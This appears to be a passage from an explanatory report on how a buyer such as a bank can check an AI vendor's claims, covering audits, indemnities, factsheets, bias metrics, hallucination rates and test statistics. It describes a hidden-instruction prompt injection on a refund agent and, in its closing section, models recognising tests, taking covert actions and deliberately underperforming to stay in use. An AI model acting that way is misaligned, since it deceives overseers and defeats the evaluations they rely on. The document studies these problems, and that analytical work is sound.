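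The bank also has to check what the report covers, because a salesperson could describe companies with very different reports as "having a SOC 2". According to KPMG, the examination concerns the controls that management has put in place to meet its own service commitments. If the developer never listed "no training on customer data" among those commitments, the accountants had no particular reason to test it. Reports also differ in the categories they cover. ContractPodAI's *2024 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2025), from a company that sells AI software for managing contracts, covers security, availability and confidentiality, but not privacy or processing integrity. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), from an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers only the design of its security controls as of August 1, 2025.

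The processing integrity category of a SOC 2 report does not necessarily cover false answers. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria* defines it as processing that is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized, but only as far as the company's own objectives require. A refund agent could pass if it credits the right account with the amount it decided on. The accountants would check whether it should have decided on that amount only if the vendor had set an objective about it.

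Buyers also have to trust the examiner. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates preparation for such audits, of fabricating evidence for its customers. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the accusation covered both SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an information security standard, and alleged that Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper review. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputed this and attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates.

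A buyer learns little from the wording of a report, whether or not the accusation against Delve is true. If it is true, buyers had been accepting worthless reports until the whistleblower came forward. If Delve is right, honest reports are so alike that an outsider can mistake them for fakes. A buyer should therefore find out who signed the report. The bank can do this in an afternoon, but a small firm with no compliance staff may never do it.

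### ISO/IEC 42001

SOC 2 applies to payroll software as well as chatbots, but ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is specific to AI. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work.

An auditor from a certification body first reads the organisation's documents, then interviews staff and checks records to see whether practice matches the documents. The auditor expects to find an AI policy approved by senior managers, a risk assessment, an assessment of how the systems could affect people, and a list of the controls the organisation has adopted, with reasons for any it has left out. The auditor also expects records of internal audits and of how the organisation dealt with the faults found. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between.

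For the bank's agent, an auditor might ask whether the vendor has listed false answers as a risk, who is responsible for them, what error rate the vendor accepts, and what happened the last time the rate exceeded that limit. The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate, so a vendor that accepts 1% false answers and one that accepts 8% can both get the certificate if they can justify their limits and follow their procedures. Because the certificate covers the vendor's process, a bank that wants to know how often the agent is wrong still has to measure it. AIUC-1, a newer certificate for AI agents, is partly an attempt to fill this gap by testing the product.

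Process certificates establish even less about whether a model has hidden aims. The vendor may list scheming as a risk and state that it relies on the developer's tests. An auditor can confirm that the vendor obtained, read and filed the test report, but the model may still have aims that the tests missed.

A process certificate gives a buyer some evidence, because a vendor that keeps no record of incidents and has nobody in charge of testing would fail the audit, and such a vendor is probably more likely to sell a bad agent. But the certificate may not meet Spence's condition for a signal, which is that better sellers can obtain it more easily than worse ones. Much of the work is writing procedures and keeping records, and a large, careless company with a compliance department may find that easier than a careful company with twelve employees.

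### Copyright indemnities

An indemnity is a seller's promise to pay if a particular thing goes wrong, so the buyer doesn't need proof that it won't. Copyright is the main example in AI. Developers trained their models on other people's writing and pictures, and businesses worried that copyright owners might sue them for using the output. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers of its Copilot products, and IBM and Google made similar promises within weeks, as Mondaq's *OpenAI's Copyright Shield Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI-Created Content* recounts.

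Anthropic's current terms are typical. If someone sues a customer claiming that its paid use of the service, or the output, infringes intellectual property rights, Anthropic defends the customer and pays what the court awards. This covers claims about Anthropic's training data, and the liability cap of 12 months' fees doesn't apply. The terms exclude some claims, including those that arise from the customer's own input or its changes to the output. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers also lose protection if they disabled or ignored OpenAI's filters and safety features.

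Copyright indemnities work because the claims are easy to trace and price. The owner of a work has a reason to look for copies and comes forward under their own name, and a court sets the damages. The developer also knows much more than the customer about what went into the model, so it is better placed to carry the risk.

An indemnity could also serve as a signal, like Grossman's breakdown guarantee, if it costs more to a developer that chose its training data carelessly. But the big developers all offer similar indemnities, so a buyer can't use them to choose between those developers, though they do cover most of the buyer's loss.

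No comparable promise covers what the bank most wants to know. Anthropic provides its service and the output "as is", disclaims any warranty that the output is accurate, and requires customers to tell their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. In those terms it warrants only that it has the authority to sign and that signing doesn't break its corporate rules. OpenAI makes users of Dots (its personal agents) and related features responsible for the actions those agents take on their behalf.

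Developers have a fair reason not to indemnify customers against false answers, because the harm depends on what the customer uses the model for and who checks the result, and the developer controls neither. But an indemnity would also be hard to enforce. A cardholder who believes a false answer doesn't know there is anything to claim, and neither does a bank whose agent falsifies its records. Someone harmed without ever dealing with the bank or the vendor may not know that an AI system was involved. A vendor could offer to pay $10 million if its agent turned out to have hidden aims, and the offer would cost it very little because hardly anyone could ever collect.

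### Model cards and factsheets

A buyer can ask the seller to describe the AI system itself in writing. Researchers proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document in which a developer states what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it falls short. In a factsheet, a vendor gives similar information about a finished product. The EU will require technical documentation for high-risk systems, but most model cards and factsheets are voluntary.

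Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied what vendors write in the GovAI Coalition's factsheet. The coalition began among US state and local governments in 2023 and now includes more than 600 public bodies. Vendors that want to join it or sell to its members usually have to complete the factsheet, which has 23 open-ended questions about matters such as training data, performance and bias. The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and collected 39 completed factsheets. Two researchers scored each factsheet from 1 to 3 on several topics, using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

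Vendors did best at explaining their products' intended use, on which 16 of the 39 got the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One of them disclosed only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". On performance, 21 reported no results, and 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring it without giving a number.

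The numbers that vendors did give were hard to use. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test, and none of the 39 vendors reported results on a publicly available dataset. An outsider can't check such a figure, and a vendor whose system is right 60% of the time on ordinary questions can get to 90% by choosing easier ones. Other vendors answered the performance question with business results, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time it takes to write a report. Those results may well be true and useful to know, but they don't show that the reports are accurate, since a tool that makes things up can also save a lot of time.

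Grossman's and Milgrom's models of disclosure predict much fuller answers than vendors gave, and the interviews help explain the difference. Vendors expected their answers to become public under freedom of information laws and reach their competitors. Many had built their product on another company's model and did not know what data it was trained on. A buyer therefore could not tell whether a vendor had left an answer blank to hide a bad result, to protect a trade secret or because it did not know the answer.

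Vendors also faced few consequences for leaving answers blank. The coalition's review mainly checked whether the factsheet was complete, not whether the answers were accurate or technically sound. Some buyers weren't looking for technical detail. A finance specialist in a small city told the researchers that what mattered was how the product solved the problem. Several vendors treated the factsheet as advertising, which is reasonable enough since the coalition publishes completed factsheets in a searchable registry.

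Kuehnert and colleagues still defend factsheets as the start of a dialogue in which officials can follow up on vague answers. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through mandatory human review, the city can ask who the reviewers are and what they look for. One privacy specialist described a vendor that answered imperfectly but openly because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it. The researchers recommend that the coalition not certify quality based on factsheets alone, and they expect good oversight to also need independent audits, pilots and testing.

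This defence is persuasive only for cities with staff who can ask follow-up questions and understand the replies, and many cities lack them. The study found that agencies often rely on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as a rough guide to whether a vendor is sound. An official who wants to know whether a chatbot treats residents fairly may therefore end up with evidence that the vendor controls access to its servers. Nobody has misled the official, and the certificate may be accurate, but a vendor that wins a contract with a security certificate has little reason to pay for a bias test next time.

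The study is small and covers people who had already chosen to join a disclosure scheme, so its percentages may not hold for AI vendors in general. The scores also measure how informative the answers were, not whether they were true. A vendor that invented a detailed test result would have scored higher than one that honestly left the box empty.

### Where this leaves the bank's five claims

The bank can consider the uptime claim settled if it agrees on a definition of an outage and keeps its own log. The data promise is reasonably well supported if the bank has a clause from the vendor, a matching clause between the vendor and the developer, and a Type 2 report from each company that covers confidentiality and specifically tests the controls on training. Even then, the bank would be relying on the accountants for a fact it can't observe.

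These documents don't prove the vendor's claims about bias, false answers and hidden aims. But if the factsheet gives an error rate and explains how the vendor measured it, the bank can at least try to reproduce that number.

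## What tests can measure: bias, error rates and rare failures

A buyer can reproduce a vendor's figure only if it knows what the vendor counted, on which cases, and how many cases there were. Two honest vendors can measure bias in different ways and reach opposite results. Common errors are difficult to measure mainly because checking answers takes work. A convincing test for failures that happen once in a million conversations needs more cases than almost any buyer can check.

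### The impact ratio and its rivals

A common measure of bias in hiring is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a hiring tool advances 30% of one group and 20% of another, the second group's ratio is 20/30, or about 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so this tool would fall below the threshold. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, point out that the 0.8 threshold is a rule of thumb and not the legal standard for discrimination.

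The ratio doesn't show how many people the tool assessed. Rates of three in ten and two in ten also give 0.67, but a difference of one person could easily be luck. Even with 100 applicants in each group, a tool that treats both groups alike would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. With 1,000 in each group, it would almost never do so. A buyer should therefore ask for the counts as well as the ratio.

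The ratio also takes no account of whether the decisions were right. Suppose 100 men and 100 women ask the bank's agent for a refund, and under the bank's rules 60 of the men's complaints and 40 of the women's are valid. Two vendors offer agents that behave like this:

| | Men refunded | Women refunded | Impact ratio | Men's valid complaints refunded | Women's valid complaints refunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
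| Agent A | 56 | 44 | 0.79 | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 72% | 88% |

Agent A turns away valid complaints from men and women at the same rate, but its impact ratio is just under four-fifths. Agent B has a perfect impact ratio of 1.00, but it turns away 28% of the men who have valid complaints and only 12% of the women who do. Each vendor can truthfully call its agent the fair one. An agent that decided by tossing a coin would also have an impact ratio of about 1.00.

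Better engineering doesn't remove this conflict. Suppose an agent refunds a share *h* of valid complaints and a share *f* of invalid ones, with the same rates for men and women. It refunds 0.6*h* + 0.4*f* of the men and 0.4*h* + 0.6*f* of the women. The difference is 0.2(*h* − *f*), which is zero only if the agent refunds invalid complaints at the same rate as valid ones. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) cites a more general proof that when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, no method can achieve all three of equal selection rates, equal error rates and scores that mean the same thing for each group.

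The better measure depends on how far the bank trusts its own definition of a valid complaint. If the definition is sound, equal treatment of valid complaints seems the better aim. But if the bank's rules require paperwork that women are less likely to have, a test based on those rules will miss the unfairness, and the gap in refund rates may be the only sign of it. The bank should pick its measure before it sees any results, because otherwise the vendor will probably pick one that makes its product look good.

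### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

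The law is a natural experiment in making companies disclose a property that outsiders can measure, but a rough one, because nobody did the same count in a similar city without such a law.

Few employers published audits at first. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for the documents of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this description, and two employers with the same tool can reach different answers. An employer without a published report may have no such tool, may have decided the law doesn't apply, or may have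 an audit it prefers not to publish.

An employer with a bad ratio had good reason not to publish it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost much more, while a published ratio may help someone bring one. Unlike buyers in Milgrom's model, job applicants couldn't assume the worst when an employer published nothing, because many of these employers may have had nothing to disclose.

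Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116, published in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the finding of Wright and colleagues that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. The earlier study covered 386 ratios in 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If 4% of ratios fall below 0.8 and are scattered at random, about 70% of reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one. A vendor could therefore claim a 96% pass rate from the same results that a critic could use to say most reports show a problem.

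Many of the ratios were also unreliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits they far outnumbered those who had. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, which gives women a ratio of 0.9, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the ratio would be 0.75 if none of them advanced and 1.08 if they all did. Gerchick and colleagues applied this kind of extreme assumption to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though they consider the assumption unlikely. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

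An employer reading such an audit may also learn little about its own hiring, because the law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. If there is too little real data, an auditor may use test data, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that auditors may also leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose it.

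Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city department responsible for the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consultancy that conducts these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The 32 companies had all published something, so they were probably among the more conscientious.

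The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations but declined to start looking for violations that nobody had reported. The department has since gained money, staff and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), so it may now catch more violations than its record up to mid-2025 suggests.

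The impact ratio is easy to calculate. The problems in New York were who decided whether to calculate it, which applicants they counted and whether anyone checked. A bank that tests its own agent with matched refund requests avoids most of these problems because it chooses the cases and knows which customer each one represents.

### Repairing bias from outside

If the bank finds a gap, it usually can't retrain the model and can only adjust the model's decisions, for example by setting a lower threshold for one group. In September 2026, McConvey and colleagues tested six published methods for doing this on a different product, the early warning systems that colleges buy to identify students at risk of dropping out. Advisers contact the students these systems flag, so a struggling student whom the system wrongly rates as likely to succeed doesn't get a call.

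The researchers had records of 168,550 students at a public college in Ontario. They couldn't experiment on the vendor's model, so they built one of the same general type and treated it as a sealed product. They tested each method on about 42,000 students whose records they hadn't used to build the model or set up the method.

One method almost eliminated a gap between men and women in a system that predicts which students will succeed. Before the adjustment, the system correctly identified 96.6% of the women who went on to succeed and 93.1% of such men. Afterwards, it identified 99.8% and 99.5%. But the method achieved this by rating nearly everyone as likely to succeed, and the share of struggling students whom the system missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. A college administrator who checked only the results for successful students would have thought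 that the system had become fairer.

Another method made the groups' success ratings almost equal by flagging about half of all students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

Two methods helped the wrong group because, as the researchers implemented them, both assumed that the smaller group was the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the system already rated 91.6% of them as likely to succeed, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. One method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised the share of them rated likely to succeed to 95.6%. The system had been missing 56% of struggling international students, and this method increased that to 77%.

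When the researchers set the methods to favour the group with the lower ratings instead, one narrowed the gap from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points but missed more struggling domestic students, and the other had no effect.

McConvey and colleagues call it "fairness theatre" when dashboard figures converge while the errors people experience stay the same or get worse. The study covers one college and a replica of the vendor's model, and the researchers don't expect the exact error rates to apply elsewhere. The mechanism should still carry over. A vendor whose refund agent has a poor impact ratio can turn Agent A into Agent B without making it better at recognising valid complaints. So the bank should ask for the number of wrong refusals and wrong refunds in each group, before and after any repair.

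### Hallucination rates

False answers are easier to define than unfair ones, but published error rates are also easy to misread. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, asks models factual questions on a broad range of topics in a test called AA-Omniscience. A model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline to answer. The company's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer:

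hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

Leading models differ widely on this measure. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the others from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% | November 2026 |
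| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% | October 2026 |

A model's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it either gets wrong or declines, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are false. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a rate of 59%. It gets 59 questions wrong and declines 41. Another model answers only 400 correctly and has a rate of 11%. It gets 66 wrong and declines 534. The first model gives slightly fewer false answers despite its much higher rate. These accuracy figures are invented, but GPT-6.2 Astra did come second among all models for factual knowledge while guessing on most of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

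A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero but be useless. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes an index from −100 to 100, which it says rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. If right and wrong answers count equally, the first invented model would score about 84 and the second about 33. Whether equal weighting is right depends on the buyer. For a bank, a refusal might cost a few dollars because a member of staff takes over the conversation, while a false answer about a loan could cost thousands.

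The figures also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, it rose to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra. The test changes too. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that model's rate on a November 7 version of the test, compared with the 11% published in October. If both figures are right, a revision of the test cut the model's rate by more than half. A buyer should be wary of comparing GPT-6.2 Astra's November figure with the other models' October figures, although the revision alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 59% to 4%.

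### Prompt injection

Attackers cause some errors deliberately. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read while working. For example, a customer might upload a receipt with instructions in tiny white print to refund $5,000 and close the case. A person would ignore them, but an agent may follow them because the receipt and the bank's instructions both reach the model as text.

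To test for this weakness, a tester sets up a realistic task, plants an instruction and checks whether the agent carries it out. The tester repeats this with many tasks and wordings, and reports the share of attacks that succeed. The tester also has to run the same tasks without an attack, because an agent that refuses to read receipts would resist every injection but fail to complete its tasks.

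Google puts the success rate of such attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon at 0%, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). That is a good result, but its value depends on how many attempts the testers made and how hard they tried. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 50 test attempts will probably all fail, but a criminal who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

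Attackers also adjust their methods when an attack fails, which a test using a fixed list of attacks can't reproduce. If the list circulated last year, the test mostly measures whether the developer has seen it. In a more demanding test, skilled people or another AI model get a set number of attempts at each task and adjust their wording after seeing how the agent responds. The tester then reports the share of tasks in which at least one attempt succeeded. The bank should ask which kind of test a vendor's figure comes from, because the attack success rate for the same agent could be far higher in the second.

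### What the bank's own pilot adds

The published tests cover the developer's model, but the bank is buying a vendor's product. The agent may look up the bank's fee schedule before it answers, which should prevent many memory errors but can introduce new ones, such as quoting last year's schedule. Only a trial with the bank's own rules and customers can measure the combined result.

Suppose the bank's staff check 500 pilot conversations, chosen at random, and find false answers in ten. The observed rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 3.6%. That is probably good enough to decide whether to continue, but not to choose between two similar vendors. If the second vendor's agent gave false answers in 15 of 500 conversations, chance could easily explain the difference.

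The bank would need to check about 3,800 conversations from each vendor to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 2% from a true rate of 3%. At five minutes per conversation, that would take more than 600 hours in total. A large bank could pay for this work if the product will handle millions of conversations. A small firm would probably read 50 conversations and choose based on its impression of them.

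The bank can also use a pilot to plant its own injection attempts and send its matched refund requests. It can test in the languages its customers speak and include the questions its call centre already finds difficult. The vendor doesn't know these cases in advance, so it can't have tuned the product to them.

Pilots also have weaknesses. Customers who volunteer for a trial may be more patient and more comfortable with technology than other customers. The staff who check the answers need to know the correct ones, and they may overlook an error that sounds convincing. The result applies only to the version the bank tried. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the error rate may change as much as OpenAI's hallucination rate did between releases. The contract should therefore require notice of a new model and give the bank time to repeat the test.

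### The rule of three

A pilot with no failures is harder to interpret. Suppose the bank checks 500 refunds and finds that none went to the wrong account. The true failure rate may be zero, but it may also be one in 1,000, because at that rate a sample of 500 would probably contain no failures.

Statisticians have a simple way to put a limit on the rate. Let *p* be the chance of failure in one trial. If trials are independent, the chance that *n* trials in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

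(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Here, 95% confidence means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial.

For 500 clean refunds the limit is 0.6%. If the agent handles a million refunds a year, as many as 6,000 could still go to the wrong account. The limits for lower rates are discouraging:

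| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures that a billion uses could bring at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

Running three million trials may be affordable, because the agent can talk to simulated customers day and night, but people would need 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years, to check the conversations at five minutes each. A program can check for some failures. For example, it can compare the account that received a refund with the account in the complaint, and it will hardly ever be wrong. Whether the agent gave bad advice is a matter of judgement, so the bank would need another AI model to mark the answers. If that model caught only 80% of the bad ones, the limit would rise from 3/*n* to 3/(0.8*n*). Somebody would first have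 to establish the 80% figure.

With one failure in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*, so ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about 4.7 million trials. The tester may prefer to fix the fault and test again, which is legitimate only if the new count starts from zero. Repeating the test on an unchanged system and publishing only the clean run is not legitimate. If the system's true failure rate is exactly the limit that a clean run would establish, each run has a one in 20 chance of being clean, so a vendor that ran 20 separate tests would have a 64% chance of at least one clean run to show its customers.

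The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, that conditions in use match those in the test, and that the system does not react to being tested. Real tests often do not meet the first two assumptions. A tester might reach three million trials by taking 3,000 complaints and having a program reword each one 1,000 times. If the agent handles all versions of a complaint alike, the test contains closer to 3,000 independent trials, and the limit is one in 1,000.

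At 10,000 conversations a day, a test of three million would take 300 days, and conditions can also change in that time. The bank may launch the agent in a new country, or fraudsters may discover it. The model may not stay on sale long enough to finish the test. According to Huxiu, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon about two weeks after it opened Gemini 4 Argon to paying users.

### Going beyond direct testing

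Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before chatbots. A common target for software that could bring down an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, a test would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on 1,000 computers. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing can't establish reliability at that level.

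Butler and Finelli also examined whether developers could reduce the testing needed to show that failures are rare by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 30,000 hours, independently of each other, both should fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But programmers who work apart still tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could confirm by experiment that such rare failures are independent, because that would take about as much testing as measuring the whole system directly.

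An AI vendor that uses one model to check another can overstate how reliable the pair is. If the agent makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 conversations and the checker misses one mistake in 1,000, the vendor might advertise a failure rate of one in a million. That figure is right only if the checker does no worse on the conversations that confuse the agent. Two models that learned from much of the same text may well miss the same problems. If the checker misses one in ten of the agent's actual mistakes, the combined rate is one in 10,000.

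Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system and watches it run without failure should give it about an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. Similarly, for repeated trials, if the observer initially considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, then after *n* clean trials the chance that the next *n* are also clean is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or just over a half. For such an observer, a month without failure makes another such month about as likely as not, but is little evidence that the system will run for ten years without failure.

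An observer who wants to be more confident needs other evidence, such as a design simple enough to analyse or a long record with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini thought such evidence helps but falls far short of supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours. That claim is harder to support for a large language model than for the software they had in mind, because nobody wrote the model's rules line by line and its developer can't check them one at a time.

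An ordinary test records only whether the model failed. A more recent approach tries to get more information out of each trial. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated, for each question, how often the model would give a harmful response if asked repeatedly. A question might have a one in a million chance of producing instructions for a dangerous chemical. An ordinary test would almost certainly record that question as safe and miss the risk.

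The researchers then compared the highest of these probabilities, *p*, across samples of different sizes. It grows with sample size because a larger sample is likely to include a more dangerous question. They found that −ln(−ln *p*) rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions, so each tenfold increase in questions shrinks −ln *p* by about the same factor.

Suppose the highest probability of a harmful response to any one question is 10⁻⁸ among 100 questions and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in questions, the highest probability will be about one in 32,000 among 10,000 questions, one in 2,400 among 100,000, and one in 340 among a million. So a test of 1,000 questions that produced no harmful responses could still be used to forecast them among a million. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts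 could predict harmful behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. The behaviours included help with dangerous chemistry and attempts by a model to gain power.

This method improves on counting failures, but it is more useful to developers than to buyers. A developer can read the probability of a particular response directly from its model. A bank that sees only the text of the replies would have to ask each question many times to estimate even a moderately small probability. The method also relies on the larger set of questions resembling the smaller one. If an agent fails only when an account number has a certain format, and no such number appears in the sample, the probabilities measured on the sample may not reveal the failure.

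Neither the rule of three nor this kind of forecast allows for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

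## Why passing tests does not prove that a model is not scheming

Suppose the bank asks whether the model has hidden aims, and the vendor forwards a report from the developer showing that the model passed every test for scheming. Even if the report is accurate, how much it should reassure the bank depends on how often a scheming model would pass the same tests, and the report almost certainly leaves that figure out.

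### What a pass is worth

A test helps only if aligned and scheming models would respond to it differently. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much it helps:

chance of scheming after a pass = *s* · *q* / (*s* · *q* + (1 − *s*) · *a*)

Here *s* is the chance of scheming before the test, *q* is the chance that a scheming model passes, and *a* is the chance that an aligned model passes. Suppose the bank starts with *s* at 5%, and *a* is 99% because an aligned model occasionally fails through some harmless slip. If *q* is only 10%, the chance of scheming after a pass is 0.005/(0.005 + 0.9405), or about 0.5%. If a scheming model recognises the test and *q* is 95%, the chance after a pass is 0.0475/(0.0475 + 0.9405), or 4.8%, so the bank has learned very little from the test.

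| How often a scheming model passes | Chance of scheming after a pass | Chance of scheming after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 83% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 72% |
| 95% | 4.8% | 21% |
| 99% | 5.0% | 5% |

Even a test that a scheming model passes 95% of the time is worth running, because a failure would raise the probability of scheming from 5% to 21%, which should stop the purchase. But only about 12 in 1,000 such tests would end in failure, and a vendor is unlikely to send the buyer a report of a failure.

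Running more tests works well if a scheming model has a fresh chance of slipping up on each one. If such a model passes each test half the time, ten passes in a row would lower the probability that the model is scheming from 5% to about one in 18,000. If it passes 95% of the time, they would lower it only to 3.4%. And if the same team wrote all ten tests, a model that recognises one by its style will probably recognise the other nine, and ten passes would then be little stronger evidence than one.

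After a model passes a test, the bank should also worry more about schemers that are good at passing tests. Suppose a scheming model is equally likely to be a clumsy one that passes 10% of tests or a perceptive one that passes 95%. The first pass lowers the chance of scheming from 5% to 2.7%, but the second lowers it only to 2.4%, because any schemer that passed the first test is very likely the perceptive kind. A developer that keeps retraining a model until it passes has the same problem, since a schemer that results is likely to be one that is good at passing tests.

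All these figures are invented, and nobody knows the right ones. There is no record of scheming models on which to base the 5%. To measure *q*, researchers would need models that are known to scheme. They can deliberately train a model to misbehave, but it may be easier to catch than a model whose aims nobody planned. They can more directly measure how a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test.

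### How recognising a test changes behaviour

In an early study from 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research counted covert actions before and after deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. The rules in this study prohibited covert action. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of test cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards. A seller could present this as a thirtyfold improvement.

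But Hobbhahn (2025), one of the Apollo researchers, reports in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert behaviour rose when the researchers removed the model's awareness of the test and fell when they added it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model noticing tests more often. The researchers had tried to prevent this by throwing out training examples where the model mentioned being tested. Awareness still rose, even though the training run was very small, and Hobbhahn expects the same for every developer that uses modern training methods.

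Models do not always behave well in tests they recognise. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Apollo's tests of Meta's Muse Spark, which had the highest rate of stated test awareness Apollo had seen. In its reasoning, the model named Apollo and METR and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning staged temptations. It still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed to stay in use.

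A model's output also doesn't include everything the model represents internally, so Anthropic has begun to examine those internal representations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal numbers into sentences. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not write this in its output.

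Anthropic now uses such readings to score its models. In its behavioural audit, AI investigators put a model through written scenarios. For Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, two investigator models each worked through the same set of about 2,100 scenarios, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Another AI investigator, which can read the model's internals, then reviews transcripts, and a judge scores each one from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made.

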